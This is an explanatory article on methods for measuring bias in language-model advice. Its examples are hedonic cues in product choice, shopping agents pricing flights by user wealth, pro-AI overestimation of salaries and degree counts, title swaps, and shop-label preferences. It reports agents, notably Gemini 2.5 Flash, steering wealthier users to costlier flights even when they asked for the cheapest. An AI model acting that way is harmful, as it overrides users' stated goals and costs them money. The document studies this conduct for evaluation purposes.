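Some of this movement is reasonable. A buyer who calls a purchase a treat has said something about what she wants, and the more expensive knife may suit her better. Movement in response to the payment cue is harder to defend, because the buyer keeps any unspent balance in both versions, so a dollar saved is worth nearly the same to her. Of the five pairs of cues, this one probably comes closest to an irrelevant change. It also had the smallest effect, which is somewhat reassuring, though 36% is still a lot.

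A model can also move in the right direction without weighing the options as the user would. Sun and colleagues describe the value of a product with quality $q$ and price $p$ as

$$u = \alpha_Q\, q - \alpha_P\, p$$

where $\alpha_Q$ and $\alpha_P$ are the weights on quality and price. A model that follows this rule picks the premium product when $\alpha_Q(q_1 - q_0) > \alpha_P(p_1 - p_0)$, with 1 for the premium product and 0 for the standard one. If a buyer wants a treat, quality should count for more relative to price. The model should then react more strongly to differences in quality and less strongly to differences in price.

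To check this, the researchers varied the price and the described quality of the premium product in small steps. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both of the expected changes, and 12% showed the opposite of both. The models' choices were still coherent, since doubling the ratio of premium to standard price cut premium choices by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling the quality ratio raised them by 44. But a wish for a treat would change how models weigh quality against price, and the cues often pushed them towards the premium product without that change. A tester can look for this by raising the premium price step by step, with and without the cue, and noting the price at which the model stops choosing the premium product.

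Earlier material in a conversation can have a similar effect. In seven of the smaller models, Sun and colleagues placed eight example problems about other products before a neutral question. The models chose the premium product 49% of the time when all eight examples had functional cues and 74% when all eight had hedonic ones. This effect is a good reason to start a new conversation for each profile in a responsiveness test, even though past purchases may be evidence of a person's taste.

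### Dearer flights for richer users

People disagree about whether a user's wealth should affect the advice. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wealth in 325,000 experiments on 13 models, reported in *Et Tu, Brute?*, a preprint from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University. The models acted as shopping agents that searched a catalogue and could look up information about the user. They chose from 200 flights between Denver and Chicago, 200 health insurance plans or 200 doctoral programmes in computer science, and prices were the same for every user.

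The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex, who differed in finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each attribute had two values, and the 32 users covered every combination ($2^5 = 32$). Each of the 16 wealthy users therefore had a poor counterpart who was the same in the other four respects. An agent recommended five options at a time, and the researchers compared their mean prices:

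$$\Delta = \bar{P}_{\text{wealthy}} - \bar{P}_{\text{poor}}$$

Users made four kinds of request. For flights, they asked for any flight, the cheapest, the most comfortable, or one under 200 dollars. Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. The table shows the gaps in dollars for three models. The first two columns average over all four requests in the condition where agents could look up the user's full profile.

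| Model | Flights, all requests | Insurance per month, all requests | Flights, "cheapest" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 198 | 284 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 177 | 217 | 208 |
| GPT-5 | 107 | 191 | 21 |

To find out which fact was responsible, Priyanshu and colleagues blocked the agents' access to one attribute at a time. Blocking financial data shrank the flight gap to between −11 and +17 dollars for every model. Blocking employment data didn't close it, and GPT-5.5's insurance gap grew from 122 to 171 dollars a month. Agents could also work out a user's wealth from email. When Claude Opus 4.8 could open only two messages, its flight gap was 248 dollars. No model showed a significant gap when it could see only subject lines.

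A model can look up a user's finances without acting on them. GPT-5-nano looked them up in 87% of runs, but its flight gap was only 13 dollars.

### Why the cheapest-flight request matters

Richer users may want more expensive options. Someone who asks only for a flight to Chicago hasn't said how much she would pay for comfort, and her wealth is evidence about that. View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* made the same point about a different study, in which models recommended sponsored flights more often to users who seemed richer. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that a price gap alone doesn't show whether users are better or worse off. If a rich traveller states no preference, a model could well be right to offer her a better seat.

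This defence fails once the user asks for the cheapest flight. She has made price the criterion, so her wealth no longer helps to work out what she wants. The five cheapest of the 200 flights have the same mean price for every user, so $\Delta$ should be zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging 336 dollars to wealthy users and 128 dollars to poor ones, from a catalogue that included a 91-dollar flight. In Science X's *Some AI agents use personal information to upsell wealthier individuals*, the co-author Niloofar Mireshghallah says of such a request that "knowing I can afford more should not change that goal".

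People who ask for the "cheapest" flight may mean the cheapest reasonable one, since few want two stops to save ten dollars. That could explain why both rich and poor travellers paid more than the minimum, but not the gap of 208 dollars between them, because it applies equally to both groups. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the agent took "cheapest" to mean cheap relative to what the user could comfortably afford. Flights are a cleaner test than their insurance request, which left more room for interpretation because it asked for the cheapest plan "covering basics".

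The result is much weaker for the other two models in the table. Their gaps of about 20 dollars are above zero but small compared with their averages for all requests. Most of Claude Opus 4.8's gap therefore seems to come from users who left the price open or asked for comfort, and richer users' tastes could still explain that part. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a large gap on the request that rules out this explanation.

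Setting a price limit reduced the gap more than asking for the cheapest option did. With a limit, the gap fell close to zero for most of the capable models, though again not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of that reduction comes from the limit itself, because an agent that obeys a 200-dollar limit can choose only fares between 91 and 200 dollars, so the gap can't exceed 109 dollars.

Agents can also miss the cheapest option because they never look up the relevant figures. Market Business News' *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* describes an experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University, in which eight models had to request each detail about coffee products separately. When the goal was vaguely worded, the models chose the coffee with the lowest price by weight in 89% of sessions if requests were free, but in only 29% if each request carried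 a simulated charge of ten dollars. When the goal was precise, they chose it in 94% and 83% of sessions. It therefore helps to keep a record of what the agent looked up, as Priyanshu and colleagues did. Incomplete searching could produce a gap between rich and poor users only if the agent searched differently for them, and the record would show whether it did.

These gaps may be larger or smaller for real customers. The users in the study were fictional and either clearly rich or clearly poor, and each conversation had only one request. OpenAI says its consumer shopping product differs from the version of ChatGPT in the study, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds*.

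## Comparing estimates with recorded outcomes for matched options

A model can use every fact in a prompt correctly and still give bad advice, because users rarely supply all the figures it needs. Someone who asks which job to train for usually leaves the model to estimate what each job pays. If the model overestimates what AI jobs pay, it will rank them too high even when it takes the user's goal and budget into account.

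Someone could defend such a model by saying that AI jobs really are better. We can test this claim by comparing the model's pay estimates with recorded pay, both for AI jobs and for a matched baseline of other jobs.

### From recorded pay to a measure of bias

The comparison takes five steps:

1. Choose an outcome that somebody has recorded and that a model can estimate, such as annual pay.
2. Sort the cases into blocks whose members share the recorded attributes that affect the outcome, such as occupation and state. Keep only the blocks that contain both AI and non-AI jobs.
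3. Hide the grouping from the model. Ask about each job in a separate conversation, leaving out the recorded pay and any hint that the study compares AI jobs with others. The title has to stay in, because the test measures how the model reacts to it.
4. Compute the signed percentage error of each estimate.
5. Compare the average errors of the two groups within the blocks.

If $Y_i$ is the recorded pay for job $i$ and $\hat{Y}_i$ is the model's estimate, the signed percentage error is

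$$e_i = \frac{\hat{Y}_i - Y_i}{Y_i} \times 100$$

Here are two invented jobs from the same block, with pay in dollars.

| Job | Recorded pay | Model's estimate | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI engineer | 120,000 | 138,000 | +15% |
| Software engineer | 100,000 | 105,000 | +5% |

The model's estimate for the AI job is 33,000 dollars higher than its estimate for the other job, and the recorded difference is 20,000 dollars. The measure of bias is the difference between the two percentage errors, and the error for the AI job is 10 percentage points larger. If the model had estimated 126,000 dollars for the AI job, both errors would have been 5% and the measured bias would have been zero, even though its estimate for the AI job would still have been 21,000 dollars higher.

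Keeping the sign of each error matters because a model can favour an option while underestimating it. Estimates of 108,000 dollars for the AI job and 85,000 dollars for the software engineer would be 10% and 15% too low, so the model would still favour the AI job by 5 percentage points. Averaging the errors without their signs would show only that the model was less accurate about the software engineer.

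One pair of jobs proves little, because the two could differ in many unrecorded ways. A study needs hundreds of pairs so that differences unrelated to AI can average out.

### Salary estimates for visa filings

Trabelsi and colleagues took the jobs in their study from filings for the H-1B visa, which lets US employers hire foreign workers for specialised jobs. Before applying for the visa, an employer must file a form with the US Department of Labor that describes the job and its pay.

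The revised version of their test uses 2,004 records in 655 blocks. Jobs in a block share an occupation, a state and a wage level, which is one of four official grades based on the experience and training a job requires. On average, the models overestimated the recorded wage by 11.03% for AI jobs and by 3.51% for the matched jobs. The difference, adjusted for the blocks, is 7.52 percentage points. This equals the unadjusted difference between the two averages, as expected when every block contains equal numbers of both kinds of job.

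In the January 2026 version, Trabelsi and colleagues found a larger gap for proprietary models (10.29 points) than for open-weight ones (4.24 points). The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 13.01 points, followed by GPT-5.1 at 11.26, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 9.41 and Grok 4.1 Fast at 4.87. These four figures average 9.64, not 10.29, possibly because some models gave no usable estimate for some jobs. Nine of the ten open-weight models also overestimated AI jobs by significantly more than other jobs; the exception was Mixtral-8x7B, whose gap was indistinguishable from zero.

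The January sample contained 2,000 job titles, half of them AI titles, from 385 of the 950 blocks that had both kinds. To stop a few large blocks from dominating, the researchers allotted places in proportion to the square root of each block's capacity, which they capped at ten titles of each kind. A block with ten of each got about three times as many places as a block with one of each, rather than ten times.

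The January blocks matched jobs on occupation, state, industry and full-time status, but not wage level, so an AI job for someone with a doctorate could end up in the same block as an entry-level job. The significance test also treated every title as an independent observation, although jobs in the same block are similar. Adding the wage level removed an obvious difference between the groups but made another problem worse.

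### Could the recorded wage show a real AI premium?

Trabelsi and colleagues describe the outcome in the revised test as the *prevailing wage*, an official figure for what workers in an occupation and area typically earn at a given level. An H-1B employer must pay at least the prevailing wage or what it pays its own comparable employees, whichever is higher. In a news release, the Department of Labor (2026) said that the prevailing wage "serves effectively as a wage floor". A correct estimate of a job's pay will therefore often be higher than its prevailing wage, so the 11.03% and 3.51% alone don't show that the models overestimate pay.

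The gap between the two groups could still indicate bias if the prevailing wage rose whenever employers paid more for AI skills. This is unlikely because of how the Department of Labor sets the wage. Its proposed rule to raise these wages, *Improving Wage Protections for the Temporary and Permanent Employment* (2026), describes the current method in detail.

Most of the figures come from a federal survey that covers more than 830 occupations and collects data from about 1.1 million workplaces over three years. The survey records what workers in an occupation earn, but not their skills, training or responsibilities. Neufeld and Nice (2026), in *Improving the integrity of worker protections with evidence-based prevailing wage reform*, criticise the system for this reason and propose using tax and employment records to tabulate pay by experience and education. Their tables still wouldn't separate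 AI jobs from other jobs in the same occupation.

The survey doesn't record skill, so the Department derives the four wage levels from the spread of pay. Level I, the lowest, is the mean of the bottom third of wages in the occupation and area, and Level IV is the mean of the top two thirds (Department of Labor, 2020). Levels II and III lie between them. The four levels are roughly at the 17th, 34th, 50th and 67th percentiles of pay.

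Suppose nine software developers work in one area and earn 60, 70, 80, 90, 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140 thousand dollars. The bottom three average 70, which is the Level I wage, and the top six average 115, which is the Level IV wage. An employer files for two Level IV jobs in that area, an AI engineer at 130 and an ordinary developer at 118. The prevailing wage is 115 for both.

If a model predicted exactly what the employer would pay, its estimates would be 130 and 118. Their errors relative to the prevailing wage would be 13.0% and 2.6%, a gap of 10.4 points in favour of AI. The test would show a biased valuation even though both estimates were exactly right.

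When the Department determines a job's prevailing wage, its staff use the title, along with the duties and requirements, to choose an occupation and then to decide how far above Level I the job belongs. An AI title could therefore raise the wage by putting the job in a better-paid occupation or at a higher level. The revised test removes both effects because it compares only jobs with the same occupation and level. Within an occupation, area and level, the survey-based wage is the same whatever the job is called.

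The occupation categories in this system are broad. Five of them made up about 47% of all filings in the 2024 fiscal year, and software developers were the most common. If machine-learning engineers and people who maintain company websites are both filed as software developers, the benchmark could fail to show a large difference in their pay.

Jobs in the same block can still have different prevailing wages for reasons largely unrelated to AI. The blocks match on state, but wages vary by local area, so a job in San Francisco has a higher prevailing wage than the same job in a small Californian town. The prevailing wage also depends on the filing date, because the Department updates the wages every 1 July (Dehaeze, 2026, *Department Of Labor's Proposed Rule To Increase Wage Levels For Immigration Sponsorship*). A few filings use a private wage survey instead of the federal one, and a private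 survey with a separate category for AI engineers could record a premium.

Recorded wages in the filings were roughly 2.7% higher for AI jobs than for matched jobs. If the recorded figures are prevailing wages, that difference probably reflects where the jobs are located, and it is a poor estimate of how much more employers pay for AI skills.

A real pay premium of roughly 10% for AI jobs would explain the whole result. The models' estimates averaged 1.1103 times the recorded pay for AI jobs and 1.0351 times the recorded pay for matched jobs, so the first ratio is about 7.3% higher. Recorded pay was also about 2.7% higher for AI jobs, so the models put pay for AI jobs roughly 10% above pay for matched jobs. If employers really pay 10% more, the models' estimates have no AI bias, but the test would still produce a gap of 7.52 points.

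The defence also depends on what the researchers asked for. In January, they asked for "the yearly salary in USD for this position", which most naturally means what the employer would pay. The defence wouldn't work if they had asked for the official prevailing wage, because the title shouldn't change that figure once the occupation, area and level are known.

It isn't entirely clear which figure the revised test used. Trabelsi and colleagues call the outcome the prevailing wage, but in an appendix they describe filtering the records by the fields for offered pay. If they compared the estimates with offered pay, most of this objection disappears, because an employer sets that figure for the particular job and can pay more for AI skills. If they used the prevailing wage, their result shows only that AI titles raise the models' estimates by more than they raise an official minimum, not that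 the models overestimate what AI jobs pay.

Repeating the analysis with offered pay as the outcome would be an easy way to settle this, since the models' estimates already exist and the filings contain the figure. If the gap stayed near 7.5 points, the case for biased valuation would be much stronger. Offered pay is also an imperfect measure, because employers can state a range and the figure may leave out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of pay at technology companies.

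The benchmark level is also a policy choice. The proposed rule would move Level I from the 17th to the 34th percentile, raising the average Level I wage from $73,279 to $97,746, according to the US Small Business Administration Office of Advocacy's notice *DOL Proposes Rule to Increase Wage Levels for H-1B Visa* (2026). An estimate of $80,000 for an average Level I job would go from 9% too high to 18% too low, even if neither the model nor employers' pay changed. The final rule was under review at the White House budget office in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes* (2026).

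### Credentials awarded by AI programmes

The revised version of *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* includes another test, whose outcome is a direct count, so it avoids the prevailing-wage problem. Trabelsi and colleagues asked 11 models to estimate how many degrees or other credentials a US academic programme awarded in a given year. They compared programmes in artificial intelligence with those in 15 neighbouring computing fields, such as computer science, information technology and systems security.

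The unit of comparison is a *programme-year*, meaning one programme at one institution and award level in one academic year. The sample has 608 programme-years from 2022 to 2024, half of them in AI. They fall into 286 blocks. Programme-years in the same block match on several features, including whether a record from the previous year exists and, if so, roughly how many awards it shows.

The models received the programme's title and description, the type of credential, and the institution's size, sector and state. They also received the previous year's number of awards if there was one. They didn't receive the institution's name, the number they had to estimate or any indication of which group the programme belonged to.

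Signed percentage error doesn't work well here. A new programme may award no credentials in its first year, which leaves the percentage error undefined. Even when the count isn't zero, an overestimate produces a larger percentage error than an underestimate by the same factor. If there were 10 awards, an estimate of 20 is an error of +100%, but an estimate of 5 is an error of only −50%. A model that doubles half of the counts and halves the rest therefore appears to overestimate by 25% on average.

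Trabelsi and colleagues therefore used a *zero-adjusted log ratio*, which has the form

$$\ell_i = \ln\frac{\hat{Y}_i + c}{Y_i + c}$$

where $c$ is a small constant, commonly 1, that keeps the bottom of the fraction above zero. The logarithm makes doubling and halving equal and opposite, apart from the small effect of $c$.

Suppose a model estimates three awards for a new programme that made none. With $c = 1$, the ratio is 4/1, or 4. If it estimates 43 for a programme that made 40, the ratio is 44/41, or about 1.07. The model is wrong by three awards in both cases, but the error raises the ratio far more for the new programme. This matters because AI programmes tend to be newer. Of the AI programme-years available for the study, 73% had a record from the previous year, compared with 93% of the others.

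To compare the groups, the researchers averaged the models' errors for each programme-year and fitted a regression of the form

$$\bar{\ell}_i = \alpha_{b(i)} + \beta\,\mathrm{AI}_i + \gamma x_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\alpha_{b(i)}$ is the average error in the programme's block, $\mathrm{AI}_i$ is 1 for AI programmes and 0 for others, $x_i$ is the previous year's awards, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the residual. The coefficient $\beta$ is the extra error for AI programmes. It was about 0.25, and since $e^{0.25}$ is about 1.28, the ratio of estimate to actual count was 28.47% higher for AI programmes than for matched non-AI programmes.

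This is a relative figure. If the models estimated the number of awards correctly on average for the other programmes, they overestimated it by about 28% for AI programmes. If they estimated 25% too few awards for the other programmes, they estimated about 4% too few for AI programmes. In both cases, the estimates are biased towards AI programmes relative to similar ones.

Trabelsi and colleagues repeated the analysis with narrower comparisons.

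| Comparison | Programme-years | AI programmes' relative overestimation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 neighbouring fields | 608 | 28.47% | 12.80% to 46.32% |
| Core general computing | 270 | 36.99% | 13.74% to 65.00% |
| Computer science only | 84 | 38.94% | 5.34% to 83.25% |
| Only programmes with a previous-year record | 462 | 14.57% | 0.28% to 30.89% |
| Programmes at the same institution | 116 | 32.56% | 0.22% to 75.34% |

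The difference didn't shrink when AI programmes were compared with those in the more similar fields of general computing and computer science, so it probably isn't due to comparing AI with unrelated fields, such as training for network technicians. Universities with AI programmes may also differ from other universities in ways that aren't in the records. Comparing programmes within the same institution helps address this and gives a similar estimate, but only 54 institutions contributed to it, and the interval barely excludes zero.

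Part of the difference arose because some programmes were new. When the researchers kept only programmes with a record from the previous year, the difference fell by about half. A rough calculation from the two figures suggests the difference was around 85% among programmes without such a record.

One explanation is that a model relies more on the label when it has less information, and the words "Artificial Intelligence" lead it to predict a popular programme. But the programmes without a record may not be comparable. An AI programme without one has probably just opened and has hardly any graduates yet, whereas a missing record for an information technology programme may instead mean that it made no awards that year. The model would then be misjudging the age of the programme rather than overrating AI. The 14.57% is therefore the safer figure, although its interval runs from almost zero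 to more than 30%.

The difference also varied by year, at 17.65% in 2022, 7.69% in 2023 and 54.49% in 2024. Only the 2024 figure was statistically significant, and Trabelsi and colleagues rightly don't claim a trend. They drew the sample only once, so they can't say how much a different random selection of programmes would change the result.

The number of credentials a programme awards measures its size, not its worth to a student. A model that overestimates the number of AI graduates may rate AI programmes highly, or it may only rate them as popular. More graduates could even be a reason to choose another field, since they will compete for the same jobs. The credentials test has the sounder benchmark, but the salary test measures something that people seeking career advice care about more directly.

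### Which jobs count as AI

Academic programmes have official subject codes, but someone has to decide which job titles count as AI. In January, Trabelsi and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, do this. They told it to count "Machine Learning Engineer" as AI but not "Senior Data Scientist", because a data science title had to mention AI or machine learning.

For the revised version, a Qwen model scored the titles, and the researchers left out those with intermediate scores. They asked a human expert to classify 200 of the 981 different titles without seeing the model's labels, the wages or the salary estimates. The expert's labels matched the model's for 190 of the 200, differing on nine of the 100 titles the model had labelled AI and one of the 100 it had labelled non-AI.

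Mistakes like these would usually make the salary gap look smaller, because they put some ordinary jobs in the AI group and some AI jobs in the ordinary group. If the expert was right, the 200 titles are typical, and the mistakes were unrelated to pay, then the measured gap is 0.91 − 0.01 = 0.90 times the true one. A measured gap of 7.52 points would then mean a true gap of about 8.4.

Mistakes related to pay could have the opposite effect. Suppose the classifier tends to label a title AI when it sounds prestigious, and the models also overestimate pay for prestigious titles. Part of the gap would then reflect prestige. A large effect of this kind is unlikely, because the expert who audited the labels would have moved few titles. The audit can't show how the results would change if the ambiguous titles had stayed in, so the findings apply only to jobs whose titles clearly mention AI or clearly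 don't.

Matched jobs still differ in other ways. The January prompt gave the title, occupation, city, industry code and number of positions but not the employer, and AI jobs may be more common at companies that pay well. If so, a model could reasonably estimate higher pay for an AI title because the title is a clue to the kind of employer. That estimate would look biased when compared with a prevailing wage, but not when compared with offered pay, which reflects the employer's generosity. Swapping only the title on a single job description keeps all other stated details the same, though the title can still imply something about the employer.

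### When all the models agree

In the programme test, the estimated difference favoured AI for all 11 models. Trabelsi and colleagues report this agreement but don't use it as a statistical test, because the models aren't independent. Companies train them on much of the same text, two are Qwen models, and all of them estimated the same programme-years. The probability of all 11 erring in favour of AI would be 1 in 2,048 only if the models were independent and each was equally likely to err in either direction.

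A standard formula shows how much the dependence could matter. If the errors of $k$ models have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their average is about as precise as the average of

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent models. With 11 models and a correlation of 0.5, this is 11/6, or fewer than two. The 0.5 is only an illustration, and the true correlation could be higher or lower.

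The researchers averaged the models' estimates before the regression, so that each programme-year counts once instead of 11 times. They also allowed for repeated observations of the same programme in different years. The resulting interval, from 12.80% to 46.32%, mainly reflects uncertainty about the programmes rather than about how a twelfth model would behave.

The difference varied widely between models. It was 91.73% for Claude Sonnet 5, 73.54% for Mistral Medium 3.5 and 54.51% for Llama 3.3 70B, while the median model, Gemma 4 31B, was at 22.24%. For five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra at 11.85% and Grok 4.3 at 8.74%, the confidence interval included zero. Without Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Medium 3.5, the overall difference falls from 28.47% to 18.84%, which is still significant. To know whether a particular assistant overestimates AI programmes, a user therefore needs the result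 for that model.

Agreement between models also doesn't rule out a flaw in the benchmark. If employers pay more for AI jobs and the prevailing wage doesn't reflect that, every model that accounts for the higher pay will appear to overestimate AI salaries. Adding more models would make the result look more consistent but wouldn't correct the error.

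## Changing only the label on an option

Two matched jobs can still differ in ways nobody recorded, so a gap between a model's estimates for them may not come from their titles. A *label swap* avoids this problem by giving the model the same description under two names, in separate conversations. Only the name in the prompt changes, so any difference between the answers beyond the model's ordinary variation comes from the name.

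A researcher with two real options should test each description under both labels. Here are invented estimates, in dollars, for two jobs in Texas. Job A's real title is "AI engineer" and Job B's is "software engineer".

| Description | Titled "AI engineer" | Titled "software engineer" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A, in Austin | 132,000 | 120,000 | 1.10 |
| Job B, in El Paso | 105,000 | 100,000 | 1.05 |

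Under their real titles, the jobs get estimates of $132,000 and $100,000, a difference of 32%. Most of the difference comes from the city, since the title raises the estimate by only 10% in Austin and 5% in El Paso.

Swapping titles in both directions also helps when a title doesn't fit a description. Suppose a model lowers its estimate by 3% whenever the two don't match. For Job A, this lowers the estimate under "software engineer" and makes the AI title look more valuable than it is. For Job B, it lowers the estimate under "AI engineer" and makes the AI title look less valuable than it is. The distortions cancel when the researcher averages the ratios. If she had only put AI titles on ordinary jobs, she would have underestimated the title's effect.

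### Paired job applicants and their hidden qualities

Researchers used the same idea to study discrimination long before language models. *Clear and convincing evidence* (Fix and Struyk, 1993) describes the *audit study*, in which two people who are alike in every relevant respect except one, such as race, apply for the same job, home or loan. Researchers measure discrimination by the difference in how the two fare. Real applicants may also differ in manner or appearance, so other researchers run *correspondence studies*, in which they send out fictitious paper applications whose qualifications they can make identical.

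Comparing applicants from two groups who have identical qualifications can mislead, even if the groups are equally good on average. Employers also care about qualities that a résumé doesn't show, and these may vary more in one group than in the other. Heckman and Siegelman made this criticism in 1993, and *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2010) takes it up.

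Suppose a job requires a total score of 100. The résumé supplies part of the score, and hidden qualities such as diligence raise or lower it. Their effect averages zero in both groups, but its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 5 points in group N (narrow) and 10 in group W (wide). If the effect follows a bell curve, an applicant's chance of reaching 100 is as follows:

| Résumé score | Group N | Group W |
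|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2% | 16% |
| 110 | 98% | 84% |

Unusually good and unusually bad hidden qualities are both more common in group W. An applicant with a weak résumé needs unusually good ones to reach 100, while an applicant with a strong résumé only has to avoid unusually bad ones. An employer who cares only about the chance of reaching 100 will therefore favour group W among weak résumés and group N among strong ones. A researcher who sent out only strong résumés could wrongly conclude that the employer dislikes group W or thinks its members are less able on average.

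Decker plainly describes this reversal in *What Can We Know About Discrimination in America?* Heckman (1998) concludes in *Detecting Discrimination* that audits can find discrimination where none exists and can also hide real discrimination.

Neumark's remedy is to vary qualifications that affect hiring. If employers simply dislike a group, its members should be at a disadvantage at every level of qualification, whereas the effect of unequal spread changes direction as résumés improve. *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* reassesses ten earlier studies with enough information for a correction. The housing findings held up, but just over half of the labour market estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign.

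The criticism also applies to language models when they have to choose. Suppose pay averages 130,000 dollars under each of two job titles but varies twice as much under the AI title. A model asked which job is more likely to pay over 150,000 dollars should pick the AI title, but it should pick the other if the threshold is 110,000. Neither answer would be evidence of bias. A tester who has models choose between labelled options should therefore try strong, middling and weak options under each label.

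Asking for an estimate in dollars reduces the problem. A wider spread doesn't by itself change the median salary, though it can raise the mean if a few AI jobs pay far more than the rest. It helps to tell the model whether to estimate the median or the mean.

### Swapping titles in 495 pairs of jobs

Trabelsi and colleagues added a title swap to the revised version of their salary test. Of their 655 blocks, 495 contained exactly one AI job and one other job. They tried both titles on each job in these pairs, which made 1,980 prompts per model and 21,780 estimates across the 11 models. The year, occupation, location, industry and number of positions stayed the same when the title changed.

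For each description, they divided the estimate under the AI title by the estimate under the other title and took the logarithm of the ratio. They averaged the logarithms over the two descriptions and the 11 models, then over the pairs. If $\bar d$ is the final average, the effect of the title is

$$e^{\bar d} - 1$$

For the two invented jobs in Texas, $\bar d$ is the average of $\ln 1.10$ and $\ln 1.05$, or about 0.072, which gives an effect of about 7.5%. As in the test on credentials, the logarithm makes proportional rises and falls count equally.

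Across the 495 pairs, the AI title raised predicted pay by 10.17% (95% confidence interval 8.99% to 11.35%). The effect was 10.54% for the seven open-weight models and 9.54% for the four proprietary ones. Trabelsi and colleagues didn't test the difference between these two effects, and the confidence intervals overlap. The title swap therefore gives no sign that proprietary models react more strongly to AI titles. Proprietary models did show a much larger gap than open-weight models in the January version of the matched comparison, but that version used different models and a different measure.

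The jobs in each matched pair already shared a year, occupation, state and industry, so their original prompts could differ only in title, city and number of positions. The models' estimates for the real AI jobs were already about 10% above those for the matched jobs, and the swap produced nearly the same figure. The swap adds to the matched comparison only by showing that the title caused this difference, rather than, say, a concentration of AI jobs in expensive cities.

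### How much of the 10.17% is bias

If the models predict 100,000 dollars for a job under its ordinary title, their average prediction under the AI title is 110,170 dollars. Part of this rise is justified, since recorded pay in the same 495 pairs was 2.66% higher for the AI jobs (95% confidence interval 1.37% to 4.01%). A model that raised its prediction by exactly that much would predict 102,660 dollars.

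The actual prediction is 7,510 dollars higher than that. To express the excess as a percentage, we compare it with the 102,660 dollars that the model should have predicted for the AI title:

$$\frac{110{,}170}{102{,}660} - 1 = \frac{1.1017}{1.0266} - 1 \approx 7.32\%$$

Subtracting 2.66 from 10.17 gives 7.51, which is the excess as a percentage of 100,000 dollars, the prediction for the ordinary title. The excess should be a percentage of the correct prediction for the AI title. The error is small here but grows with the percentages. If an AI title doubled the prediction and AI jobs really paid 50% more, the model would predict 200,000 dollars when the correct figure was 150,000. That is a third too high, but subtraction would give 50%.

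(The 7.51 is not the gap of 7.52 points from the matched comparison, which is a difference between percentage errors.)

Trabelsi and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0005 for the excess, about the lowest possible with 4,000 random resamples of the pairs. Chance in which pairs were sampled is therefore very unlikely to explain the excess. But the case for bias depends on whether 2.66% is the right premium to compare with, which the p-value does not test.

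The swap alone shows that the title changes the prediction, but not how wrong the prediction is under the new title. Suppose a real filing lists a database developer in Austin, and the researcher changes the title to "machine learning engineer". No employer offered that job, so there is no true salary to compare with the prediction.

A new title can justify a different pay estimate from the model, even though renaming a job doesn't change what it pays. The model has no information that the job was renamed, so it has to estimate what a job with this title usually pays, given the other details. The right comparison is therefore the pay of jobs that really carry such titles, which is why the recorded premium is necessary.

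The conclusion depends heavily on the size of that premium. The 2.66% may be too low, since it appears to come from official prevailing wages, which don't rise when employers pay extra for AI skills. If employers pay 5% more for AI jobs, the excess falls to about 4.9%. If they pay 15% more, the models' response to the title would be too small, and the same experiment would show a bias against AI jobs.

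### Other information in a job title

Trabelsi and colleagues replaced the whole title, so they changed more than the presence of the word "AI". A swap from "programmer analyst" to "senior machine learning scientist" also adds seniority and a research role. They acknowledge this limitation and would have preferred to change only the AI wording, but the filings contained too few cases where the same job had titles that differed only in that wording.

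Comparing the result with the recorded premium solves part of this problem, because the premium comes from the same pairs of titles. If research jobs pay more, the extra pay should appear in both figures. But the comparison doesn't correct for the models' guesses about seniority. The two jobs in each pair have the same official wage level, but the models weren't given the level and had to guess it from the title. If AI titles usually belong to higher-level jobs, a model is right to estimate higher pay for them, but it will look biased in this sample, which includes only pairs at equal levels.

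This could account for a good part of the excess. Suppose one AI job in five is a level higher than a comparable ordinary job, and each level adds 25% to pay. An AI title would then justify an estimate about 5% higher even if AI work itself paid nothing extra. These numbers are invented, and AI jobs may not be at higher levels. Adding the wage level to the prompt would easily settle the question.

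A researcher can better isolate the effect of the word "AI" with a smaller change, such as "data engineer" to "AI data engineer". She should also try "cloud data engineer", since a model may raise its estimate for any fashionable speciality. But she may not find enough real jobs with such closely matched titles to calculate the premium. Changing the whole title makes her more likely to find that data, but makes it harder to tell what caused the model's estimate to change.

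### The same product from different shops

Label swaps also work for recommendations. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, studied whether models prefer information from particular sources when the content is the same. They asked 12 mostly small models to choose one item from each pair of news stories, research papers or products. The products came from five categories, such as groceries and electronics, and the labels included 70 online shops. They ran every model at temperature zero.

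The product pairs isolate the label best, because both options had the same name, price and description and only the shop differed. For news, another model had written two articles on each topic, and for research, ChatGPT had paraphrased each abstract twice. The two texts meant the same but weren't identical, so their wording could affect a choice unless each source appeared equally often with each text.

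Khan and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two shops was better, without showing any product. They calculated the percentage of comparisons each shop won and used the standard deviation of these percentages to measure how strongly a model distinguished between shops. The score is 0 for a model with no preference and about 29 for one that always follows a strict ranking of all 70 shops.

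| Model | Choosing between shops | Choosing between identical products |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 28.12 | 20.16 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 27.85 | 18.29 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 24.32 | 3.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.62 | 1.35 |
| Ministral-8B | 28.76 | 0.41 |

Phi-4 and GPT-4.1-Mini showed strong preferences among shops and favored identical products from the shops they preferred. When asked about the shops, Ministral-8B ranked them with almost perfect consistency, but the shop had practically no effect on which product it chose. A tester who only asked the models about shops would have expected the label to have a large effect on all three models' choices.

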